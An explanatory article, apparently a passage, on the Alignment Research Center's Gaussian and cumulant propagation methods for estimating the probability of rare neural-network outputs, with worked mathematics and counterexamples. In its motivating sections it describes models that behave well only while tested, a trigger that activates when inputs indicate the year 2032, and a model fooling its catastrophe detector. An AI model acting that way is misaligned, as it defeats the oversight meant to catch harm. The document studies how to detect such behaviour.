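# Gaussian approximations of neural activations in the Alignment Research Center's estimates of rare model behaviour

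## The estimation problem and the layer-by-layer Gaussian method

Low probability estimation is the task of working out how often a machine learning model will produce a particular kind of output when that output is too rare to appear in a practical number of random trials. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to do this for harmful behaviour in neural networks. In one of its methods, the researcher approximates the values inside the network with a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions) and updates that distribution layer by layer. The researcher then computes the probability of the rare output from the final distribution, without searching for a harmful input.

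### What sampling cannot reach

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the formal statement. A model M turns an input x into an output M(x). The inputs come from a distribution D, and a yes/no test C equals 1 if an output has the property of interest and 0 if it does not. The task is to estimate

P[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D.

The default approach, Monte Carlo sampling, is to run the model on N random inputs and take the fraction for which C equals 1. This works when the probability p is well above 1/N. The relative error is about 1/√(Np), so estimating p to within 10% takes roughly 100/p runs, or a hundred billion for a one-in-a-billion event. When p is far below 1/N, the estimate is almost always zero. For example, a billion runs will produce no instances of a one-in-a-trillion event 99.9% of the time. As Wu and Hilton point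 out, a sample mean of zero does not show whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

Such small numbers matter because a model usually meets far more inputs in deployment than in training. In the Alignment Research Center's post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024), Mark Xu writes that a model could misbehave too rarely for the problem to appear in training, but often enough to eventually cause a catastrophe. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives the same reason for wanting better estimates. The inputs also change after training, sometimes because users look for ones that break the model, and this distribution shift can make a rare failure common. Xu considers a model particularly dangerous if it behaves well only while it is being tested. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gives the example of a model that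 acts normally until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, where a team searches for inputs that trigger the bad behaviour and trains the model on them. For the 2032 model, the team would have to forge documents convincing enough to set it off, and a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. With a good estimator, the team would not need to produce one convincing forgery. Hilton suggests randomising the details nobody knows how to fake, such as the president's name, so that the resulting distribution includes a convincing forgery, and then estimating how likely the trigger is across the whole distribution. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the larger plan to build such an estimator and train the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. All of this assumes that the test C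 is reliable, but Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than its catastrophe detector could fool it, and no method for estimating probabilities fixes that.

Xu gives a toy example of estimating the probability of an event without observing it. In this example, the test flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 directions at once, and for each direction the network has a feature that is active on one input in a hundred. If the 20 features are independent, the probability that all of them are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to confirm by sampling. Most of the difficulty of the subject lies in that independence assumption.

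### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, made the step explicit. If X and Y are two uncertain quantities and nothing is known about how they are related, the default guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. They credit the idea to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao.

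Their leading example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate directly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but treating the two events as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Known corrections raise this figure by about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, which is far too high because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. They call independence a presumption because it holds only until somebody notices a connection between the events, and then the estimate has to change. They call an algorithm that would do this in general a heuristic estimator. It would take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess that further arguments can revise.

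The presumption can fail inside a computation, as it does in a small Boolean circuit, a network of logical operations on zeros and ones. The circuit has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two AND gates, which output 1 only if both of their inputs are 1, feed a final XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. If every gate's inputs were independent, each AND gate would output 1 with probability 3/8, and the XOR gate with probability (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 2/8, or 25%, because only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), make the circuit output 1.

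The estimate is wrong because the two AND gates share an input. In one wiring that produces these numbers, the first AND gate combines (z₁ OR z₂) with (z₁ XOR z₃), and the second combines (z₂ OR z₃) with the same (z₁ XOR z₃). The estimate of 3/8 for each AND gate is correct, since each outputs 1 in 3 of the 8 possible cases. But both output 1 together in 2 of the 8 cases, and assuming independence gives a probability of only 9/64, a little over half the true value. The XOR gate outputs 0 when both AND gates output 1, so underestimating how often this happens makes the final estimate too high. Tracking how the two gates vary together, as well as their averages, would have been enough to get the right answer.

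### Means, covariances, Gaussians and cumulants

Covariance is that record. The mean of X, written E[X], is its average value, and the covariance of X and Y is

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y].

The covariance of X and Y is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The presumption of independence amounts to guessing that it is zero. The covariance of X with itself is the variance, σ², whose square root σ is the standard deviation. For a given input, each neuron in a neural network outputs a number called its activation. For a layer of n neurons, the means of the activations form a vector μ with n entries, and their covariances form an n-by-n matrix Σ with the variances on the diagonal.

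A Gaussian distribution, N(μ, Σ), is the bell-shaped distribution that its mean and covariance determine completely. Other distributions need more numbers to pin them down, and cumulants are one way of supplying them. The first-order cumulant is the mean and the second-order cumulant is the covariance. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for:

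κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Higher orders continue in the same way. For a Gaussian every cumulant above the second order is zero.

Christiano and colleagues connect the Gaussian to the presumption of independence, which in its plain form sets an unknown covariance to zero. Treating three quantities as jointly Gaussian sets their unknown third-order cumulant to zero, which amounts to guessing that the three have no joint interaction beyond what the pairs explain. They offer two further reasons. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has maximum entropy, which roughly means that it builds in the fewest extra assumptions. And if the true distribution is not Gaussian, it is unclear in which direction to expect it to differ. They think setting unknown cumulants to zero is better than having no guess, but not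 that it is the right guess in general.

The central limit theorem offers a different kind of support for the Gaussian assumption. The sum of many independent random quantities, none of which dominates, is approximately Gaussian, more or less regardless of their individual distributions. The number of heads in a thousand coin tosses is the standard example. The theorem plausibly applies to a neuron because a neuron first adds up the activations of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, mention the theorem as a loose justification for this assumption. It is loose because neurons in the same layer all depend on the same input, so their activations need not be independent.

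### The algorithm

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, may add a constant vector b, and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The most common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Covariance propagation tracks the mean and covariance through these steps.

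1. Start with a Gaussian over the inputs, N(μ, Σ).
2. Apply the weights. The mean becomes Wμ + b and the covariance becomes WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.
3. Apply the nonlinearity. Compute the mean and covariance of what comes out, on the assumption that what went in was Gaussian, and replace the true output distribution by the Gaussian with that mean and covariance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer.
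5. At the last layer, read off the probability that the final Gaussian gives to the rare event.

Step 2 involves no approximation, because the formulas hold for any distribution that has a mean and covariance. Step 3 is where the guesswork comes in. For a ReLU whose input z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output has an exact formula, which Wright and colleagues trace to work by Frey and Hinton in 1999, and so does the average squared output:

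E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The variance is the second line minus the square of the first.

When μ = 0 and σ = 1, the ReLU's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a mean square of exactly 0.5, so its variance is about 0.34. The true output is exactly zero half the time and never negative, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts about a quarter of its probability below zero. This is a terrible description of a single neuron, but it does less damage than one might expect. The next layer immediately mixes the neuron with many others, and the algorithm needs only the mean and covariance to handle that mixing. The Gaussian shape matters again at the next nonlinearity, but by then the mixing may have brought the true distribution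 closer to a Gaussian, through the central limit theorem.

The method also has to compute how the nonlinearity changes the covariances between different neurons. Wright and colleagues derived an exact formula for Gaussian inputs, an infinite series in powers of the correlation between the two neurons. For a ReLU, the first term is the old covariance multiplied by Φ(μ/σ) for each neuron, which is the probability that the neuron's input is positive. If two neurons are each on half the time, the first term is a quarter of their old covariance. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compute the variances exactly but keep only the first term for the covariances between different neurons. They drop the later terms because these make little difference in the networks they study, which are wide multilayer perceptrons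 (MLPs, the simple kind of network described here) with random weights.

Suppose C equals 1 when a particular output exceeds a threshold t, and the final Gaussian gives that output a mean m and standard deviation s. The estimated probability that C equals 1 is then 1 − Φ((t − m)/s). For a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, this is about one in a billion. The calculation takes the same amount of compute however rare the event is. Most of it goes into the matrix products WΣWᵀ, which for a network with n neurons per layer take as much compute as running the network on n inputs, up to a constant factor. The estimate is sensitive to errors in s. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the propagated one, the threshold in this example is only five standard deviations above the mean, and the probability is nearly 300 times higher.

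### A worked example

Christiano and colleagues first wrote the algorithm down for arithmetic circuits, which consist of additions and multiplications instead of neurons. Their example is to estimate

E[(z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂)],

where z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

The mean of z₁ + z₂ is 0 and the mean of 1 + z₂ is 1. If we track only means, the presumption of independence multiplies these and gives an estimate of 0. But both factors contain z₂. Covariance propagation starts from Cov(z₂, z₂) = 1, and adding the constant 1 to one side and the unrelated z₁ to the other doesn't change this. The factors therefore have covariance 1, and the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. Expanding the product confirms this, since the only term with a nonzero mean is z₂², whose mean is 1.

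There is no approximation anywhere in this, because the mean of a product always equals the product of the means plus the covariance. The Gaussian assumption enters one step later, if the circuit goes on to use the result. The covariance of a product XY with a third quantity Z depends on how all three vary together, which means and covariances do not settle. Treating the three as jointly Gaussian gives

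Cov(XY, Z) = Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X],

and from there on the numbers are guesses. Christiano and colleagues write that in small random circuits and shallow neural networks the guesses were often much more reasonable than those from means alone. They give no figures, and they add that it is easy to construct circuits where the method does worse than nothing.

### From circuits to networks

That algorithm, from Appendix D.3 of the 2022 paper, reappears two years later as "Method 1: Gaussian Distribution" in the Alignment Research Center's post on tail risk. Xu says explicitly that the two are the same. The post applies the algorithm to whole layers instead of single additions and multiplications. Its catastrophe test C is also a neural network, attached to the end of M, so a single chain of layers leads from the input to a yes-or-no output.

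Xu also explains why step 3 matches the mean and covariance. Of all Gaussians, the one with the same mean and covariance as the true output has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. This measure is an average over the true distribution and mostly reflects typical outputs, so the best-fitting Gaussian can still approximate the tail poorly.

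The post also suggests using the method in training. A team could choose the input mean and covariance that maximize the estimated probability of catastrophe, then train M to lower that estimate. This resembles adversarial training, except that the team searches for a distribution of inputs and doesn't have to find a specific bad input.

Researchers outside ARC have also worked on covariance propagation. Gast and Roth published a version in 2018 that tracked means and variances but left out the covariances between neurons, and Wright and colleagues developed theirs to measure how uncertain a network's output is when its input is noisy. ARC is interested in the tail of the output distribution, and for that purpose Xu presents the Gaussian method only as a simple illustration of layer-by-layer activation modelling. This wider approach uses a family of distributions to describe each layer and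 a rule for getting from one layer's description to the next. Gaussians with moment matching are one choice. The post's second method describes a layer as a sum of features that switch on independently, each with its own distribution. Xu chose the layer-by-layer framework because it is easy to explain and still contains the core difficulty, but considers it fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the network computed each value.

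The Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, also from 2024, says that a full solution would need activation models that can represent a much richer range of properties. The most direct extension keeps the same algorithm and tracks cumulants above the second order, as Wu and colleagues did in 2026. The Center's accompanying post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes the overall algorithm as a form of the 2022 one and attributes the improved accuracy to new details in how it runs.

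## What mathematics says about when the approximation holds

Maximum entropy and moment matching are reasons to default to a Gaussian when only the mean and covariance of a layer's activations are known, but neither implies that the true distribution is close to Gaussian. The central limit theorem implies that it is close under certain conditions, which a network may not meet.

### A sensible default can be badly wrong

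Christiano and colleagues call maximum entropy the simplest justification for the Gaussian assumption, while the Alignment Research Center's post on tail risk relies on moment matching. Neither justification guarantees accurate probabilities. For example, a fair coin toss scored as +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, so both lead to the standard Gaussian, which gives a 16% chance of a value above 1 when the true chance is zero.

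Underestimates can be much worse. Even if the propagated mean and variance of an output are exactly right, Cantelli's inequality allows the probability that the output lies at least six standard deviations above its mean to be anything from zero to 1/37, or 2.7%. A Gaussian gives one in a billion. Narrowing the range requires knowing something about the distribution's shape.

Maximum entropy also fails to determine a distribution once higher cumulants are specified. Christiano and colleagues consider a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth-order cumulant of 100, and find that no distribution with these values has the most entropy. Suppose a Gaussian variable's value is replaced, with a tiny probability ε, by a value large enough to supply the required fourth-order cumulant. As ε shrinks, the entropy approaches the Gaussian's, while the sixth-order cumulant grows without limit. So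 the low-order cumulants are compatible with an extreme event of almost any size and rarity, and maximizing entropy does not determine which.

The central limit theorem is the only one of these arguments that could show the approximation to be accurate, because it is about the true distribution. ARC did not rely on it at first. Christiano and colleagues develop the Gaussian assumption, extend it to higher cumulants and discuss uses in machine learning without mentioning the theorem, and the 2024 post on tail risk does not mention it either. In the technical supplement to their 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues do use it. They treat the weight matrix as large and unstructured, so that each neuron's input should be close to Gaussian. They use this only to motivate tracking low-order cumulants, and they prove separately how fast the higher ones shrink.

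### What the central limit theorem needs from a layer

The central limit theorem has several versions with slightly different conditions. Broadly, the weighted sum that feeds a neuron must have many terms, a few terms must not account for most of its variance, and the terms must be independent or only weakly dependent.

Even a wide layer can contribute only a few nonzero terms to a sum on any given input. Suppose that each of 200 neurons independently outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, so that two are on at a time on average. The chance that ten or more are on is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Even with the usual adjustment for whole numbers, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is roughly 800 times too low. Because the neurons are independent and contribute equally, the whole error comes from how rarely they switch on.

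Training can also produce one very large weight, or one neuron whose activations are much larger than the others'. The distribution of the sum then takes the shape of that single term's distribution. If the term is the output of a ReLU, a large share of the probability is at one point, where the ReLU outputs zero.

Weak dependence is the hardest condition to meet, because all the neurons share an input. Suppose a model reads both English and French, and many of its neurons are more active on French. The distribution of a sum over those neurons has one peak for each language, and adding more such neurons moves the peaks further apart. The problem is much milder in networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues put the typical covariance between two different neurons in a layer of width n at order 1/√n, while the variances stay the same size as n grows. The covariances can be larger in trained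 networks, because nothing in training keeps them that low.

The algorithm also assumes that a whole layer is jointly Gaussian, which can fail even if every neuron is Gaussian on its own. For example, let X be a standard Gaussian, and let Y equal X or −X depending on a coin toss. Both are standard Gaussians and their covariance is zero, so a joint Gaussian model treats them as independent. Under that model, the chance that both are more than 3 away from zero is 0.0027², or about 7 × 10⁻⁶. But X and Y are always the same distance from zero, so the true chance is 0.0027, about 370 times higher.

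### Random inputs and random weights

As the width of a network with random weights goes to infinity, the network becomes a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any fixed set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. This well-known result describes how the outputs vary across random draws of the weights. Estimating the risk from a particular model requires knowing how its output varies over inputs while its weights stay fixed, so the result does not show that the Gaussian approximation holds in that case. Wu and colleagues call the distinction between random weights and varying inputs critical, and note that most of the theory of wide random networks is about random weights.

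For any given input, a wide network's output can be approximately Gaussian across random draws of the weights, yet far from Gaussian across inputs once the weights are fixed. For example, if there are only two possible inputs, a fixed network has at most two possible outputs, however wide it is. In their supplement, Wu and colleagues informally say that they expect the inputs to a wide layer to be close to Gaussian regardless of how the previous layer's activations are distributed. The two-input example shows that this is too strong, since it can only be right if those activations vary in many directions. They do in the paper's setting, where the network's input is a vector of n independent Gaussians.

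For that setting, the supplement also proves that when the weights are random and the activation functions are polynomials, the fourth-order cumulant of a single neuron's input, taken over the network's inputs, has a mean square of order at most 1/n². Its typical size is therefore of order 1/n or less. Higher-order cumulants also shrink. So as a network of fixed depth gets wider, the distribution of a neuron's input approaches a Gaussian for a typical draw of the weights.

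The mathematics for random weights does not cover weights selected by training. The Alignment Research Center says in its post that treating a trained network as a randomly sampled one would give a terrible estimate of how often it behaves catastrophically. It proposes starting with an estimate that assumes random weights, then updating it step by step with the information that training used to produce the network, but it presents this as a hope and gives no algorithm.

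### Why a good fit near the mean can fail in the tail

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, they guarantee much less about rare events than about common ones. For a sum of n independent terms with the same distribution, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the difference between the true probability of exceeding any threshold and the Gaussian estimate. The bound is a constant divided by √n, where the constant depends on the shape of the terms' distribution. Because it limits absolute error, it is informative about a probability of 0.3 but almost useless for one in a billion. If the constant is about 1, getting the bound down to 10⁻⁹ takes 10¹⁸ terms.

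For rare events, the relative error should be small, meaning that the ratio of the true probability to the Gaussian one should be close to 1. Harald Cramér's theorem on large deviations gives conditions for this in a sum of n terms. If the tails of the terms fall off at least exponentially, the ratio tends to 1 as n grows for thresholds x standard deviations above the mean, as long as x grows more slowly than n^(1/6).

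The exponent 1/6 comes from skewness, a measure of lopsidedness equal to the third-order cumulant divided by σ³. The skewness of the sum shrinks like 1/√n. To a first approximation, it multiplies the tail probability by

exp(skewness × x³/6),

which stays near 1 only while x³ is much smaller than √n. When n = 256, n^(1/6) is about 2.5, and when n = 4,096 it is 4. It reaches 6, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to one in a billion, only when n = 46,656. These figures are rough guides, since the constants matter as well. The range is wider, up to about n^(1/4), when the terms have no skewness. Weights of mixed sign also help, because each term's skewness enters the sum with the sign of its weight and much of it cancels.

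The sum of the squares of 200 independent standard Gaussian variables shows how large the effect can be. It has mean 200 and standard deviation 20. Its many terms are independent and equally important, so it meets every condition of the central limit theorem. Its exact distribution is chi-squared with 200 degrees of freedom, so the approximation is easy to check.

| Method | Probability that the sum exceeds 240 (2 standard deviations above the mean) | Probability that the sum exceeds 300 (5 standard deviations above the mean) |
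|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0279 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gaussian | 0.0228 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gaussian corrected for skewness | 0.0281 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gaussian corrected for skewness and the fourth-order cumulant | 0.0279 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

At a threshold of 240, the Gaussian estimate is 18% too low. At 300, it is about one-twentieth of the true value, although its absolute error is about 900 times smaller. The Berry–Esseen bound on the absolute error for this sum is about 0.1, which holds at both thresholds but is too large to be useful at 300.

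The corrections in the table come from the Edgeworth expansion, a series that adjusts a Gaussian using higher cumulants. Its first term adds

φ(x) × skewness × (x² − 1)/6

to the tail probability. The skewness here is 0.2. At 240 this removes nearly all of the error, but at 300 the estimate is still four times too low. Bringing in the fourth-order cumulant leaves it about 40% too low. Each extra cumulant moves the point at which the approximation fails further into the tail, and the rarer the event, the more of them it takes.

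Wu and colleagues compared two Gaussian estimates of a rare output's probability in random networks. One used a mean and variance propagated through the network, and the other used a mean and variance measured by sampling. The two performed similarly, which means that here too most of the error came from ignoring cumulants of third and higher order.

### Independent features in place of a Gaussian

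One response is to use a family of distributions that can take on more shapes. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, work out the details of the second method in the post on tail risk. They describe a layer's activations as

x = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ + Gaussian noise,

where each vector v is a feature, meaning a direction in the space of activations, and each a is the strength of that feature on a given input. The strengths are independent, and their distributions need not look anything like a Gaussian. This kind of model can describe the 200 rarely active neurons above almost perfectly.

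To move to the next layer, the method fits a new set of features to the network's transformation of the old ones. Researchers usually learn features from sampled activations, but this fitting needs none. Because the strengths are independent, a computer can find the distribution of their sum in any one direction by combining the individual distributions one at a time. It can then calculate an upper bound on how poorly the new features fit. The only error in this calculation comes from rounding each distribution into small bins.

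The method allows only one nonlinear operation per step, so reproducing an ordinary layer of n neurons takes about n steps. The computing time also grows exponentially with the number of parameters used to infer each feature's strength from the activations. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson describe the method's applicability as "currently fairly narrow".

Even without samples, the fitted features may not be the ones that matter for rare events, because the measure of fit is still based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which mostly reflects typical inputs. The Alignment Research Center's post gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which could be very informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary activations. Finding a measure that would pick out such a feature is one of the method's major open problems.

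### A network that computes the same thing twice

More flexible distributions do not help with a counterexample that the Alignment Research Center's post credits to Thomas Read. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no visible pattern.

1. The first layer takes an input x and outputs the pair (x, h(x)).
2. The second layer receives this as (x, y), computes h(x) again, and outputs 1 if the result equals y.
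3. The two values are always equal, so the network always outputs 1.
4. A model of the first layer's activations cannot capture the relationship between x and h(x), so it treats y as an independent coin toss.
5. At the second layer, h(x) and y then look like two unrelated coin tosses, which agree half the time. The estimate is 0.5, and the truth is 1.

The same construction can make an event that is certain to happen look rare. If a network outputs 1 only when twenty such comparisons all succeed, each with its own function h, the estimated probability of that output falls to about one in a million.

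In reply, ARC proposes noticing that the two layers perform the same computation and treating h(x) as a single coin toss that both depend on. This gives the correct answer, but requires modelling all the layers together. A Gaussian model of L layers with n neurons each would need a covariance matrix with (Ln)² entries, compared with n² for one layer at a time. Even that matrix would not be enough if h has no visible pattern, because the propagation formulas would not show that its two copies agree. The estimator would need some other way to detect the repeated computation.

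### The consistency-check dilemma

A model of all the layers together has to either rule out combinations of activations that no input could produce, or allow some of them. The Alignment Research Center's post illustrates this further difficulty with an example from Eric Neyman.

If a model of the activations rules out those that no input can produce, it corresponds to a real distribution over inputs, and its estimate is exactly right for that distribution. However, this restriction can make the model miss rare events. Suppose a function f has N possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that f is 0 everywhere and a 50% chance that it is 1 on exactly one input, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A reasonable estimate of the probability that f outputs 1 on a random input is 1/(2N). But a model restricted to real inputs can give a positive estimate only if f does output 1 somewhere,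 which is too hard to find out, so it will generally have to answer 0. If an output of 1 represents a catastrophe, that estimate ignores a 50% chance that the catastrophe is possible.

Suppose the Gaussian model allows some combinations of activations that the network can never produce. The network might contain consistency checks, which compare its activations with one another and always pass. Under the Gaussian model, these checks will have some chance of failing, and if the output depends on them, the estimate can be wrong by any amount.

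Two neurons are enough to show this second problem with the Gaussian method. If a standard Gaussian input passes through a ReLU, is multiplied by −1 and then passes through another ReLU, the final output is always 0, because the first ReLU's output is never negative. But covariance propagation gives the second ReLU a 25% chance of being active and an average output of about 0.09.

ARC suggests that an estimator could track moments (averages of products of activations, such as E[XY]) directly instead of deriving its estimates from a distribution. It could use a set of moments even if no distribution has exactly that set, as long as nobody knows of a specific contradiction among them. The post gives the sum-of-squares algorithm as an example of how this might work. This optimisation method uses candidate moments and checks only some of the conditions that real moments must satisfy.

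### Impossible estimates

Giving up on a distribution brings its own risks, which already appear when cumulant propagation tracks only selected correlations to save time. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three variables, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y and Z. Nobody has tracked the covariance of X and Z, so the algorithm sets it to zero. The estimate is then

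E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

which is impossible because a square is never negative. The assumption of zero covariance is at fault, since X and Z both follow Y closely and must therefore be related to each other. Maximum entropy gives a better guess of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Tracking every covariance, as the layer-by-layer Gaussian method does, also prevents the problem.

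It returns at higher orders. Take the variable from earlier with mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth-order cumulant of 100, and suppose that its third- and fifth-order cumulants are zero. If the algorithm doesn't track the sixth-order cumulant and sets it to zero, its estimate of E[(100X − X³)²] is −9,085. (The paper prints −8,485 because it uses 100 for E[X⁴], which should be 103.)

Christiano and colleagues object to replacing negative estimates with zero because it discards the information behind the estimate, and because a simple version breaks the rule that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. They want an estimator that keeps this rule and never gives a negative value to something that is provably a sum of squares. When covariances are missing, such a repair increases computing time only polynomially, but when higher moments are missing, they know of no repair that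 avoids an exponential increase.

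## Tests on networks with random weights

Most of the counterexamples above rely on structure, such as a repeated computation or a built-in consistency check. Networks with random weights have very little structure, so the Gaussian method is most likely to work on them. Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the method with Monte Carlo sampling on these networks and extended it to third-order and higher cumulants.

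### The goal of beating sampling

The paper follows a change of direction at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, ARC adopted the goal of estimating a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling can with the same compute. ARC considers this goal more concrete than its earlier ones.

ARC also proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling when given the weights and a short explanation of their structure. Given the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator should achieve a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output. The error is averaged over many questions about the same network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

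The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must work from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because there is no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave similarly. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary function, but it makes more sense for a model that might behave well only during tests.

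The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues for the conjecture on the grounds that if sampling reveals a discrepancy too large to be chance, some structure must be causing it, and that structure could be identified in an explanation. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Random networks are the easiest case because they have no learned structure to explain. In its post on the 2026 paper, ARC compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks to follow.

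### The setting

The networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each and n outputs, with no bias terms. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the activations at roughly the same scale from layer to layer. The estimator receives the actual weights and estimates the average of each output when the inputs are n independent standard Gaussians. Wu and colleagues measure its squared error, averaged over many random draws of the weights.

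Most of the paper is about averages, and one experiment is about rare events. The same method works for both because the probability of an event is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't.

Sampling with N runs gives a mean squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. Each run takes about n² operations for a network of width n and fixed depth, so reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes about n²/ε² operations.

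### How higher cumulants correct the Gaussian

Cumulant propagation tracks all cumulants up to a maximum order K, and K = 2 is the Gaussian case. Multiplying by the weights is still exact, because each cumulant of the new layer is a weighted sum of cumulants of the same order in the old one. The approximation again enters at the activation function, which Wu and colleagues handle with a Hermite expansion. This rewrites the function as a sum of polynomials suited to a Gaussian input. If the input z has mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion is

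f(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂(z² − 1)/2 + c₃(z³ − 3z)/6 + …

These polynomials are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian, so truncating the series at any degree gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree. For the ReLU, the coefficients from c₀ to c₄ are about 0.40, 0.5, 0.40, 0 and −0.40. A neuron with a different mean and variance gets its own expansion.

The coefficients show how a departure from the Gaussian changes the neuron's average output. If the input has a third-order cumulant κ₃ and a fourth-order cumulant κ₄, the average output is

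c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24 + …

The first term is the Gaussian estimate from covariance propagation, and the later terms correct it. A similar but longer formula gives the covariances and higher cumulants of the outputs, and the algorithm keeps only a limited number of that formula's terms.

Cutting this formula short works for different neurons but fails when the same neuron appears twice. For two neurons with Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

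c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2 + c₃²ρ³/6 + …

In a random network of width n, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, or around 1/16 at width 256. For the ReLU, the first term is then 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003, so dropping the second changes the result by about 2%, and by less in wider networks. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so at any width the first term gives a variance of 0.25, which is 27% below the true value of 0.34.

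Wu and colleagues fix this by using what they call power cumulants. The algorithm expands f² separately, rather than building the variance from the expansion of f. This gives the average squared output exactly for a Gaussian input, and the variance follows from it. Higher orders work the same way. For example, to find a third-order cumulant in which neuron 1 appears twice and neuron 2 once, the algorithm uses the covariance of neuron 2's output with the square of neuron 1's output.

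Repeated neurons also cause problems when K is odd. In a wide random network, higher-order cumulants are usually smaller, but those in which every neuron appears an even number of times are larger than the rest. With K = 1, the algorithm would otherwise track the means but not the variances, which do not shrink as width increases. It therefore also tracks the sum of all the variances, and does the equivalent for other odd values of K.

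Wu and colleagues tested a version without power cumulants or the extra number. Its error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and it was no longer competitive with sampling.

### What the theorems guarantee

The two main theorems apply to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, as the width n tends to infinity. Both concern error averaged over the random weights, so they don't guarantee anything about any particular network.

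- If ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, the basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². This matches sampling.
- If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², a "factorized" version does the same in time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling.

The factorized version gives the same answers as the basic one but saves time by storing the cumulants of order K in a compressed form, which is possible when K is at least 3. The theorems assume polynomial activation functions, so they do not strictly cover the ReLU networks used in most of the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to other activation functions with more work.

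The table lists the compute required and the accuracy for each value of K tested. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. The compute figures include only the leading term for the fastest version.

| K | What the algorithm tracks | Mean squared error, as a function of width | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and the sum of the variances | 1/n | 4n²L |
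| 2 | Means and covariances (Gaussian) | 1/n² | 7n³L |
| 3 | Third-order cumulants as well | 1/n³ | 30n³L² |
| 4 | Fourth-order cumulants as well | 1/n⁴ | 24n⁴L² |

### What the plain Gaussian achieves

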